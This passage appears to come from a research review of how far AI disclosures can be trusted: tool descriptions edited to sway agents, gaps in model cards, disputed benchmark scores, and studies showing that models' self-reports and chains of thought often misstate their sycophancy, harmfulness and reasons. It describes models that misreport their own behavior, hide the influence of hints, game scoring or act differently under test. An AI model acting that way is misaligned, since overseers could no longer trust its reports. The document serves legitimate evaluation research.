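In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues varied one quality of the descriptions at a time. The model chose a tool 15.9% of the time when its description was written for accuracy, and 7.1% of the time when the description's accuracy was poor. But the model had no access to the code, so it couldn't check which descriptions were accurate. It must have responded to something in the wording, such as more precise detail about the inputs. A false description with equally precise wording might have been chosen just as often.

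*Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (2025) reports that some edits to a tool's description can drastically increase how often models use it, even when the tool itself is unchanged. Developers can therefore get agents to use a tool more by rewriting its description, whether or not the new description is true.

These experiments do not show how much agents benefit when a developer corrects a false statement. For the PDF converter, the developer would have to disclose that the tool uploads the user's files. A useful test would give agents confidential documents and measure how often they still chose the converter after reading that disclosure.

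## Model cards and the results developers report

A developer can describe a tool in a sentence because somebody wrote its code for a specific job. Nobody writes out an AI model's behavior, so the developer has to test the model to learn what it does, and much of a model card consists of test results. A card can be inadequate because it omits something important, gives a score that nobody else can reproduce, or gives a correct score that poorly predicts how the model will do on the reader's own task. Researchers have mostly studied omissions, which are the easiest of these problems to count.

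### From a two-page record to a system card

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu et al., 2018) proposed that developers publish a one- or two-page record with every model. Researchers had recently shown that commercial face recognition systems made more mistakes on darker-skinned women, and buyers could not have learned this from the systems' documentation.

The proposed card has nine sections, including intended uses, evaluation data and caveats. Above all, Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to report results separately for different groups of people and different conditions. Suppose a program detects 98% of faces in 900 photos of lighter-skinned people and 60% in 100 photos of darker-skinned people. Reporting only the overall rate of 94% would hide this difference. Developers would also list unsuitable uses. Mitchell and colleagues asked for less information about training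 data because they accepted that a developer might be unable to disclose it.

Model cards now vary widely in length and scope. On Hugging Face, a site where anyone can publish a model, a hobbyist's card may be a single paragraph. The leading laboratories publish long documents, often called system cards, which also cover the safeguards around a model. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) compared documents from five of these laboratories. OpenAI's document for GPT-5 included attacks by outside testers, assessments of biological risk, and tests for deception and flattery. Anthropic's document for Claude 4.5 included investigations of reward hacking, in which a model games a task's scoring instead of doing the task.

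### Counting what cards leave out

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) is an early count, now mainly of historical interest, of model cards on Hugging Face as of October 2022. Fewer than half of the site's roughly 75,000 models had a card, though those models received 90.5% of all downloads. A keyword search of 32,111 cards found a section on training in 74.3% of them, on limitations in 17.4%, on evaluation in 15.4% and on environmental impact in 2.0%. Only 26.9% of the evaluation sections gave results, or about 4% of the cards searched.

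Newer studies differ on how many cards cover evaluation. Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues (2025), in *Model Hubs and Beyond*, had four people read the cards of the 500 most downloaded models for sentiment analysis (judging whether a text is positive, negative or neutral). Mamirov and colleagues studied 100 Hugging Face cards for many kinds of models. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, used software to convert the Hugging Face pages of 97,940 models into *AI bills of materials*, machine-readable lists of a model's data, license, limits and other details.

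| Study | Models | Share with information on evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | 32,111 with cards in 2022 | 15% |
| Kadasi and colleagues | 500 popular sentiment models | 26% |
| Mamirov and colleagues | 100 of many kinds | Over 90% |
| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 with more than 100 downloads | 0% |

The samples differ, but the zero almost certainly comes from the software. The software left the fields for performance metrics and intended use blank for every model, although many Hugging Face cards cover both. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that how the software extracts information may affect which fields it fills. Mamirov and colleagues found 52 different headings for evaluation and 97 for usage, so a program that expects fixed headings will miss many of these sections.

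The average bill of materials scored 54 out of 100 for completeness, but 20 of those points came from required fields, such as the file's format and serial number, on which every model got full marks. The average model earned about 6 of the 30 points for information from the model card. Nearly every bill of materials had a description, but only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions contained more than placeholder text.

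Counting completed fields can also give credit for answers that lack the requested information. NVIDIA's catalog page for V4, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has four fields for how the developer collected and labeled the training and testing data, all filled in with "Undisclosed". In the model card on its own site, DeepSeek answers "N/A" for the hardware and software the model requires and refers readers to its Hugging Face card. A reader can see that the information is missing or elsewhere, but a program that checks for blank fields would count these fields as complete.

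For the largest companies, the gaps are mostly in safety testing. Mamirov and colleagues had AI models search for public documents on 50 models and grade how fully the documents covered each topic. Several leading laboratories scored around 80%, while most providers scored below 60%. The documents lost about three-quarters of the points available for covering deception, and around 60% each for hallucination (stating false information as fact) and child safety. These grades measure how much a developer has written about a topic, so a detailed but false account would score well.

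### What the test of 500 sentiment models shows

Kadasi and colleagues also ran the 500 sentiment models. About 60% of the cards reported no score, and the researchers excluded some others because the card used a different measure or the test failed. For the remaining models, somewhere between 130 and 200, they compared the reported F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, with one they measured themselves. About 88% of the models scored lower in the researchers' tests than on their cards, and the researchers concluded that about 88% of authors overstate their models' performance.

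A difference between the developer's score and the researchers' score doesn't show that the developer's is wrong, because the two usually come from different tests. Almost none of the cards named the data behind the reported score, so the researchers couldn't repeat the original test. They used three well-known collections instead: tweets, Amazon reviews and sentences from financial news. If a developer reports 0.90 on hotel reviews and the model then gets 0.65 on tweets, both figures can be correct.

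Some of the pairings were unfair to the model. The twelfth most downloaded model classifies the sentiment of German text, and the researchers cite its rank of 266th on English tweets as a sign that it generalizes poorly. Other models output "Label 0", "Label 1" and "Label 2", and 23% of the models had no clear explanation of which label means positive. A tester who guesses the order wrong will record a low score for a good model. However, the researchers tested on each whole collection, including the part set aside for training, which favored some models because they had already been trained on many of the examples.

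To find out how many authors overstated their results, somebody would have to run each model on the data its author used. Kadasi and colleagues did show that a model's reported score is a poor guide to how it does on other text, which matters more to most users than whether the author was honest. They collected 1,000 Reddit comments, mostly from political forums, and had four students label them. The models' average F1 on these comments was 0.41, compared with 0.74 on their cards. Random guessing among three equally common answers would score about 0.33. The students often disagreed with one another, so some comments had no clear right answer, and no model could have scored close to 1.

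The completeness of a model's card was at most weakly related to how well the model performed. The rank correlation was no higher than 0.23, so completeness accounted for at most about 5% of the variation in the models' ranking. Completeness was more closely related to downloads, with a correlation of 0.62. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also found, in a study of 66,909 models, that the more popular ones had longer cards. Part of the reason may be that a card attracts users. When Liang and colleagues wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, weekly downloads rose moderately, although the models had not changed.

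### When two testers get different scores on the same test

Developers of leading models name the tests they use, so outsiders can try to repeat them. But *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) reports that most published scores for these models come from the developers themselves, and that independent checks arrive weeks to months after a release.

The best-known disagreement concerns o3, a model that OpenAI announced in December 2024. As Gülen (2025) recounts, the company put its score at over 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The previous record was 2%. Epoch AI, the research institute that created FrontierMath, tested the released model in April 2025 and got about 10%. The two sides had run different tests in several respects:

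- **Computation.** OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, had said that the high score came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model did far more work on each problem than usual.
- **Model version.** According to BusinessGhana, the version behind the high score probably had more computing power than the one OpenAI released.
- **Problems.** Epoch AI used an updated release of FrontierMath.
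- **Software around the model.** Epoch AI thought OpenAI might have used a more powerful *scaffold*, the program that gives a model its tools and manages its work.

OpenAI publicized the higher score, although its December results also included a lower one that matched Epoch AI's. The 25% may well be what o3 could score at great expense, but 10% was the better forecast for a customer using the released model.

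Repeated attempts do not always explain the gap between a developer's result and an independent one. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* quotes OpenAI's claim that o3-mini, a smaller model, solved over 32% of the problems on the first attempt when it could use Python. Epoch AI got 11% with its own scaffold. It suggested that the scaffold, extra computation or a different set of problems might explain the difference, but added, "We lack full insight into their methods."

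Leaked test items are another possible cause of a high score. OpenAI had funded FrontierMath, and Epoch AI later admitted it should have been more open about this, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Romer writes in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that OpenAI also had access to the problems and solutions. Epoch AI's lead mathematician believed OpenAI had not trained on them, but said the institute could not vouch for the score until it ran its own test. Epoch AI's lower result doesn't show whether leaked items raised OpenAI's score, because the differences in setup could account for the whole gap.

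When a developer counts several attempts at each problem, the reported score can rise substantially. A model with a 25% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt has a 68% chance of solving it at least once in four attempts. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) measured a similar effect for 21 models on 16 tests. Choosing the best model for each question cut errors by 54%, and choosing the best of several answers as well cut them by 82%. But this method uses the answer key to select answers, so a user without one gets the benefit only where answers are easy to check, as when a program can be run against tests.

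### Gaps that come from the setup

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government, has tested models whose developers let anyone download them. It runs them on its own servers, so it knows that nobody has changed the model behind an API. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) used the developer's recommended settings. Its results can be set beside the figures from DeepSeek's model card, as listed by the research firm SemiAnalysis:

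| Test | DeepSeek's score | CAISI's score |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 90.1% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing reported faults in real software) | 80.6% | 74% |

The GPQA Diamond result is good evidence that DeepSeek's card is accurate on that test. CAISI notes that its own scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in the prompt, the scaffold and the amount of text a model is allowed to process. These differences matter less on GPQA Diamond, where the model only has to answer a question. To fix software, a model has to search through files, edit them and run tests, so its score depends much more on its tools and on how much text it can process.

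A gap of this size can reverse a ranking. CAISI scored Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 79% on SWE-bench Verified, five points above DeepSeek V4 Pro. A buyer who compared that 79% with the 80.6% on DeepSeek's model card would have wrongly ranked DeepSeek's model higher. Scores from different testers are a poor basis for choosing between two good models, even if every tester reports honestly.

The wording of a prompt can affect scores as much as a scaffold does. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which tested a model from another Chinese company, reproduced the developer's scores on GPQA Diamond and a mathematics test, AIME 2026. On three other mathematics tests, CAISI used a short prompt from Z.ai that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a level of confidence. Without the prompt, scores were 5–10% lower. A customer who doesn't know about the prompt may get the lower scores.

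### How the choice of tests affects the picture

Developers choose which tests to include on a model card, even if outsiders can reproduce every score. DeepSeek's selection made V4 Pro look about as capable as American models released two months earlier. On tests run by CAISI, a US agency, it performed like GPT-5, which was released eight months before V4 Pro. CAISI may not be neutral when it ranks Chinese models against American ones, but it had committed to its set of tests before it saw the results.

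CAISI's own scores show where the difference arises:

| Test | Are the questions public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Yes | 90% | 91% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 97% | 92% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | Yes | 32% | 46% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 44% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Only to a few outside parties | 46% | 63% |

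DeepSeek's model keeps up on the public science and mathematics tests but falls well behind on the two with restricted questions. This pattern would be expected if its training data contained the public questions or close copies of them. But the model also falls behind on the hacking challenges, which are public, so leaked questions can't be the whole explanation. It may simply be weaker at long practical tasks than at exam questions. DeepSeek's report did not feature the two restricted tests or the hacking challenges, and CAISI's evaluation does not establish whether DeepSeek had run them and left out poor results.

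Even honest scores on well-chosen tests would leave a buyer uncertain. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* finds a fairly strong correlation, 0.72, between 34 leading models' scores on SWE-bench Verified and GPQA Diamond. But if a model scores 60% on SWE-bench Verified, the best prediction for its GPQA Diamond score is 77%, and the actual score could easily be anywhere from 61% to 93%. A company's own task, such as answering customers' complaints, may resemble neither test. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test.

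A result that a developer doesn't report may be good or bad. Z.ai published no results on hacking ability, on resistance to *hijacking* (hidden instructions that turn an agent against its user), or on safeguards. CAISI tested all three. GLM-5.2 never refused to help in ten tasks that involved building software attacks, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. However, it resisted every publicly known hijacking attack that CAISI tried. That result would have helped to sell the model, but Z.ai may never have run the test.

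### Results that count against the developer

Developers also publish results that make their models look worse. For example, system cards include tests for deception and reward hacking, which a company that only wanted to advertise would have little reason to run or publish. Mamirov and colleagues describe such disclosure as largely voluntary, apart from legal duties such as those in the European Union's AI Act.

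In 2026, DeepSeek similarly published results for V4, which NVIDIA's page reproduces. On SimpleQA-Verified, a test of short factual questions, the Pro version at its highest effort answered 57.9% correctly, and the smaller Flash version answered 34.1%. DeepSeek also published scores at lower levels of effort. On GPQA Diamond, the Pro version scored 72.9% with reasoning turned off and 90.1% at full effort. Epoch AI's 10% result for o3 would have surprised fewer people if OpenAI had presented the model's results at each setting as prominently.

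DeepSeek's reported score of 57.9% is believable evidence that V4 Pro gets many facts wrong, because few developers would invent an unflattering score. It is much weaker evidence for the company's other scores, because DeepSeek also chose the tests on which V4 Pro seemed only two months behind.

A developer can overrate its own model even when it concedes that a competitor's is better. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7's and Claude Opus 4.8's. But on PortBench, whose questions Z.ai could not have seen, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, while Opus 4.8 scored 61% and even the older Opus 4.6 scored 60%.

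## What AI models say about their traits and future behavior

A model card covers only what its developer chose to test. Asking the model about anything else takes seconds, and users can ask about situations that would be expensive or dangerous to stage. But researchers who compared such answers with behavior found that, for most traits, the answers reveal little about the particular model that gave them, even though they are usually fluent and confident. The exceptions are mostly narrow questions.

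### How researchers give a model a questionnaire

A researcher shows a model a statement such as "I often add warnings nobody asked for" and has it reply with a number from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). A model's answers vary from run to run, so the researcher repeats each item many times and averages the replies, then combines the averages for related items into a trait score. The researcher then gives the model tasks in which the trait should show and checks whether its behavior matches the score.

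*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 models' answers to two questionnaires written for people with their behavior in tasks adapted from psychology experiments. One questionnaire measures the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), and the other measures self-control. Each model answered every item 27 times under varying conditions. One task measured risk-taking by having the model decide how many of 32 cards to turn over, where good cards earn points and bad ones lose them. Another measured sycophancy, or giving in to other people's opinions, by testing whether the model changed its answer to a moral dilemma after a user stated the opposite view.

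The personality scores were stable but predicted behavior poorly. About 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, which is more than chance alone should produce. But only 52% of those links ran in the direction that psychologists find in people, and chance would give 50%. Instructing a model to play an agreeable character sharply raised its agreeableness score but had no detectable effect on its sycophancy.

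One innocent explanation for these results is that a scale built around human temperament may not fit the ways models differ, and an "agreeable" model need not behave like an agreeable person. Broad traits are weak predictors even for people, whose scores rarely correlate above 0.20 with any specific behavior.

### A questionnaire written for models

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) addressed this objection with 300 new items about things models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. The 25 models, from 17 developers, each answered every item 30 times, always in a new conversation. Contreras grouped the items whose answers rose and fell together, which produced five traits.

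For the behavior, Contreras sent each model 20 ordinary requests five times, giving 2,500 responses. Three AI models rated all of them on the five traits, and 151 people rated a subset of 300. The correlations compare the 25 models with one another:

| Trait | Self-report and human ratings | Self-report and AI judges | Human ratings and AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness (adapts to the user, engages) | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
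| Deference (stays in scope, withholds judgment) | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness (cautious, refuses unclear requests) | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness (original, opinionated) | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity (disclaimers, preambles, offers) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

People and AI judges broadly agreed about how the models behaved, so the differences between models were real. The models' self-descriptions hardly matched these differences. For instance, Llama 4 Maverick's self-description put it slightly below average in guardedness, while human raters put it almost two standard deviations above.

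The questionnaire easily passed the usual internal checks. Answers to items meant to measure the same trait agreed closely, with a consistency score of at least 0.93 out of 1, and scores from repeated runs correlated at 0.965 or higher. The questionnaire was reliable but not valid, so a tester who ran only these checks would have wrongly concluded that it worked.

Even the reliability of the answers depends on the format of the questions. Some of the 300 items described a scenario and offered four possible responses. These items covered the same tendencies as the agree-or-disagree statements but ranked the models in an unrelated order.

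Verbosity is the partial exception, but a model's verbosity score barely predicted how many words it wrote (0.12). Contreras thinks the score reflects how much unrequested elaboration readers perceive. A customer who wants short answers would learn more by counting the words in a few replies.

A developer who validates a questionnaire with only AI judges to save money may overestimate how accurate the self-reports are. On responsiveness, self-reports correlated 0.53 with AI judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's ratings of the same models. The difference between these correlations is barely statistically significant, so it may not hold up in a larger study.

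Twenty-five models is a small sample, and several share a developer. The true correlation for verbosity could plausibly be anywhere from −0.18 to 0.70, and Contreras estimates that confirming the measured 0.40 would take about 50 models. The average correlation of 0.09 is more certain, with an upper limit of 0.18. Noise in the human ratings partly explains the weak correlations, but after correcting for it, the correlations for four of the five traits are still between −0.18 and 0.26.

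### Asking about a specific intention

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, who also wrote *The Personality Illusion*, later got much better results by asking narrower questions. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) replaced general statements about being cautious with statements about intending to turn over cards carefully in a specific card game. Psychologists have found that such specific intentions correlate at about 0.47 with people's later behavior.

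The researchers tested 11 models on four tasks. They ran each model under 54 conditions, varying its standing instructions, the randomness of its answers and the policy the questionnaire described, such as avoiding losses or seeking gains. They checked whether each model behaved more carefully in the conditions where it reported more careful intentions. This differs from Contreras's test, which compares one model with another. Like any correlation, the researchers' measure cannot detect exaggeration that stays the same across conditions.

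In one version, the questionnaire and the task shared a conversation. In the other, the task began in a new one:

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty (confidence that matches accuracy) | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Stereotyped associations | −0.59 | −0.66 |

Pooling the questionnaire's measures for the first three tasks gives a correlation of 0.40 in a shared conversation, which is within the range for people. The Big Five reached at most 0.07 on the same tasks. The choice of questionnaire therefore explains part of the earlier failure, and Han and colleagues' results don't show that a model's statements never predict what it does.

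In the fourth task, when a model stated a firmer intention to avoid bias, it produced more stereotyped associations. The researchers had expected this because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show the same pattern. The relationship is strong and stable, so the stated intention does help predict behavior, but a reader who took it at face value would expect fewer stereotyped associations when there are more.

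Most of the coherence disappeared in separate conversations. Across all the tasks, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation. The correlation for Qwen 235B, one of the best performers in a shared conversation, fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

### Why a shared conversation makes answers look predictive

A language model generates each reply from all the text in the conversation so far. Suppose a tester asks whether the model would keep to a correct answer under pressure, and it replies that it would. If the tester then applies pressure, that reply is still in the text, and keeping to the answer is the natural way to continue it. The question alone can have this effect. Kocielnik and colleagues found that models asked to evaluate a policy tended to adopt it without being told to.

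Separating the conversations changed the models' sycophantic behavior more than their self-reports. The self-reports from the two versions of the experiment correlated at 0.59, so the models described themselves in much the same way in both. But how far a model gave in to the user in one version was unrelated to how far it did so in the other (−0.02). Stereotyped associations were almost identical in both versions (0.98), so the questionnaire could have had little influence on them. The correlation for honesty was in between (0.45).

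So for sycophancy, the high correlation within a shared conversation came mostly from the effect of the questions on the model's later behavior. Asking them might help someone who wants a model to hold its position later in the same conversation. It doesn't help a company that gives a model a questionnaire before release, because the answers won't be in the conversation when a customer starts to argue.

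Kocielnik and colleagues also assigned the models fixed characters, which might have given them a stable identity across conversations. The models' self-reports became more consistent, but every model whose behavior had failed to match its statements still behaved inconsistently with them. For honesty, the correlation between self-reports and behavior in separate conversations fell from 0.53 to 0.38. Giving an assistant a distinctive personality may therefore change how it describes itself much more than how it acts.

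### Stated values and actual choices

Economists distinguish *stated preferences*, which people report, from *revealed preferences*, which their choices show. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies the distinction to language models by comparing the principles a model gives in answer to a general question with its decisions in detailed scenarios. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) reports only limited agreement between declared values and choices, both for human participants and for ten models facing 3,000 dilemmas. The models made almost identical choices, with correlations of at least 0.99 between every pair, so differences in their stated values could hardly have helped anyone choose between them.

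A model's stated preferences can also be orderly without affecting its work. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, had seven models choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another. Each model's choices fitted a consistent ranking, which predicted 94% of the choices the researchers had set aside. The researchers then gave the models writing and translation tasks framed as a competition, and told them a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their entry won.

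If the rankings reflected something like motives, the models should have written better for outcomes they ranked highly. AI judges that were not told which outcome was at stake preferred the writing done for those outcomes 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

The models could have done better, because when they were urged to make an effort, they produced the preferred version 76.8% of the time. The consequences also had some effect on their work, since entries written for a harmful cause won only 40.5% of comparisons against entries with no cause attached.

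Models' preferences predict some of their behavior. Zhou and Ackerman cite Slama and colleagues (2026), who found that models' preferences predicted their advice on donations and their patterns of refusal, but had mixed effects or none on how well they performed tasks. Preferences may predict donation advice because advising somebody where to donate is close to the original question of which outcome is better. Strategic games are less like that question. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used preferences from direct questions to predict the last round of several games, where a player has no later moves to plan for. The predictions were still wrong, most consistently about how much money the models took for themselves.

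### Answers that describe AI models in general

A model's self-report can be correct without drawing on any knowledge specific to that model. For example, a model's report that it is better at school arithmetic than at advanced physics is probably correct, but it could come from statements about AI models in its training text. To distinguish self-knowledge from general knowledge about AI models, researchers have to ask the model the same question about a different model.

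Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, did so with nine behavioral tests and nine models, three of which they ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning. Each test covers many situations. In the sycophancy test, for example, each situation is an academic subject, and the researchers measured how often the model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. They then compared several ways of predicting which situations would produce more of the behavior:

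| Basis of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|
| A description of the situation, asking about the model itself | 0.04 |
| A description, asking about capable AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The exact test questions, asking about the model itself | 0.24 |
| The exact test questions, asking about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The exact test questions, using other models' answers about themselves | 0.35 |
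| The measured behavior of other models, with no questions asked | 0.53 |

Showing the model the test questions helped it predict behavior, but asking about the model itself did not. Its answers fitted other models' behavior (0.25) almost as well as its own (0.27). When the model and a different AI model were both given a record of the first model's past behavior, the second model predicted the first model's behavior better than the first model did.

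Asking models about themselves rather than about AI agents in general changed the answers in one way. On the six tests where a high rate is harmful, models estimated their own rates to be 15 percentage points lower, on average. Llama 3.3 70B put its own rate of caving in to users at 0% for every subject. If a model would give the same denial whether or not it caves in, the denial has a likelihood ratio of 1, which means it is not evidence either way.

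The larger models tested, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, described themselves about as poorly as the smaller ones, though the comparison could have missed a small improvement. On some tests, the larger models misbehaved too rarely for there to be a pattern to predict. Developers have since released stronger models.

### Predicting a single answer

Models do better when the question is much narrower. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models about their answer to one hypothetical prompt, with questions such as what the second letter of their answer would be if they were asked to continue a given list of animals. The researchers *fine-tuned* one model (trained it further on a small set of examples) to predict its own answers, and fine-tuned a second model on the same record of the first model's answers. The first model predicted its own answers better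 than the second model did. Binder and colleagues concluded that the first model had *privileged access*, meaning information about itself that an outsider with the same record lacks.

The advantage was limited to simple cases, such as predicting the second letter of an animal's name. It disappeared for long outputs, and the models were no better than outsiders at predicting their own sycophancy, which matters far more to an overseer than those simple cases.

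The conclusion about privileged access can also be disputed. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that the second model may do worse because it differs from the first, for instance in its training data. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes research in which models predicted similar models better than dissimilar ones, but had no further advantage in predicting themselves. The language study also compared models' judgments of whether sentences were grammatical with the probabilities they assigned to those sentences. According to the overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model's judgments tracked its own probabilities no better than they tracked other models' probabilities.

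Newer evidence suggests that models have a small advantage in predicting themselves, even without special training. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) gave models tasks such as predicting the fourth word of a reply without reasoning first. Models generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them. GPT-5.2 could also predict, to some extent, which side of an ethical dilemma it would choose after thinking at length. Its prediction was closer to its eventual choice than its immediate answer was. But a model is always more like itself than like any other model, so the objection about similarity applies here too.

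The origin of the advantage matters to an overseer mainly because it affects how far the advantage extends. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) note in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that Binder and colleagues' finding fits a model that simulates its own answer and reads off the result. Simulation can work when the question includes the prompt, but it can't easily reveal how often the model would mislead users over thousands of conversations, because no single run contains that number.

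Blandfort and Pawar tried to teach four models how often they behave in particular ways by fine-tuning them on records of their own behavior. The models got better at predicting the behavior in the records, but the training also changed how they behaved, so their new self-descriptions partly described the models as they were before the training.

### Tendencies acquired in training

In some experiments, models have described a tendency that nobody had told them about. In the best-known case, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a behavior, such as writing insecure code or taking risks, with no text describing it (*Tell me about yourself*, 2025, summarized in Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, 2026). When asked afterwards, the models could name the behavior. One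 answer was "The code I write is insecure" (quoted in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, 2026).

General knowledge of AI assistants doesn't explain an answer like that, because most assistants would not give it. In a stricter test that Singh and colleagues describe, Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained models to weigh the features of a decision by randomly chosen amounts. The models then accurately reported those amounts, which no outsider could have guessed.

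Vaugrante and colleagues tested whether such self-descriptions keep up as a model changes. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or on insecure code, either of which can make a model harmful in unrelated conversations, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. They then trained the models again on correct examples to undo the damage. At each stage, they measured how harmful the replies were and had the models rate their own harmfulness, both on a scale from 0 to 1. All the scores started close to zero:

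| Stage | Measured harmfulness | Self-rated harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| After wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| After corrective trivia training | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| After insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| After corrective code training | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Across the 15 versions, the two measures had a rank correlation of 0.79, far higher than any correlation in the personality studies. But in the second row, the trivia models' self-ratings recovered much faster than their behavior, mainly in the two smaller sizes. A developer who used self-ratings to decide when a model was repaired would have stopped too early.

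Other attempts had mixed results. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, produced behavioral self-awareness with a very small modification to a model, but found that it was specific to the subject of the training. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned the model Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful examples and asked it whether it resembled a description of a well-behaved AI system or one of a misaligned system.

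The models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice chose the misaligned system at least 96% of the time. Those trained on insecure code, bad legal advice or bad security advice chose the well-behaved system every time. Yet across ten replies to each question, these three gave at least one harmful reply to 65%, 92% and 97% of the questions, respectively. When the insecure-code model was shown one of its harmful replies beside an alternative, it picked its own as the more likely answer only 14% of the time, compared with 97% for its harmless replies.

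Weckauff and colleagues suggest that even the accurate self-descriptions may not come from self-examination. Training on harmful advice may lead a model to play a malicious assistant, which would call itself malicious if asked. If so, the self-description is accurate only when training happens to change both the model's behavior and how it describes itself in that role.

### When self-reports do predict

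Models' answers about themselves have predicted their behavior mostly when the question was close to that behavior, such as a question about one particular answer, a tendency instilled by recent training, or an attitude to the exact task. Among the attitudes that Kocielnik and colleagues tested in separate conversations, only those about honesty kept a substantial positive correlation with behavior, and two models accounted for much of the remaining coherence. An overseer would therefore have to measure each behavior in each model at least once to establish whether the model's answers predict it.

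A change in a model's answers can also be more informative than the answers themselves. The three models that called themselves well-behaved still rated their own misalignment between 0.28 and 0.41, at least seven times the score of 0.04 for the model before fine-tuning. Somebody who saw only which of the two descriptions they chose would have missed this increase, which is visible only by comparison with the earlier score.

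As with privacy labels, admissions are probably stronger evidence than denials. Half of the six harmful models chose the well-behaved description, so even if every harmless model also chooses it, the likelihood ratio in favor of harmlessness is only 2. Few harmless models are likely to describe themselves as misaligned, which would make that answer much stronger evidence, but six models trained from a single original are too few to estimate how much stronger.

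## What AI models say about why they acted and what they did

A question about a model's traits asks for a forecast. After the model has acted, an overseer can ask about something that has already happened, and there is often a record to set beside the answer. Suppose a coding agent finishes a job and reports that it raised a time limit because the log showed slow replies, that it was unsure whether the new limit was high enough, and that all the tests now pass. Each claim needs a different check:

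| Claim | What it describes | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The log showed slow replies, so I raised the limit | The reason for an action | Repeat the job with the slow replies removed from the log, and see whether the agent still raises the limit |
| I was unsure about the new limit | The state of the model's own processing | Compare the claim with measurements from inside the model |
| All the tests pass | Work done | Run the tests |

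Anyone with access to the project can run the tests. Changing the log means redoing the whole job, and looking inside a model requires its weights (the numbers that training produces), which API customers don't have.

### Testing a stated reason with a hint

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called a *chain of thought*, reads like an explanation, and researchers often treat it as one. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, had an AI model classify excerpts from 1,000 papers that used chains of thought. In 217 of them, including 14 of the 35 medical papers, the method or a safety argument depended on the text showing how a model reached its answers.

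A hint experiment tests whether such an explanation includes something that affected the answer:

1. The researcher asks a multiple-choice question and records the answer, say B.
2. The researcher asks the question again with a hint added, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is D.
3. If the model now answers D, the hint probably caused the change, because nothing else in the prompt is different.
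4. The researcher then checks whether the written reasoning mentions the professor.

Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023 with two models that are now obsolete, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one version, they reordered the options in the prompt so the correct one was always in the same position. As Barez and colleagues recount, the models often picked the option in that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The explanations never mentioned the pattern and instead gave detailed reasons for whatever answer the model had picked.

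In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

### How often newer models mention the hint

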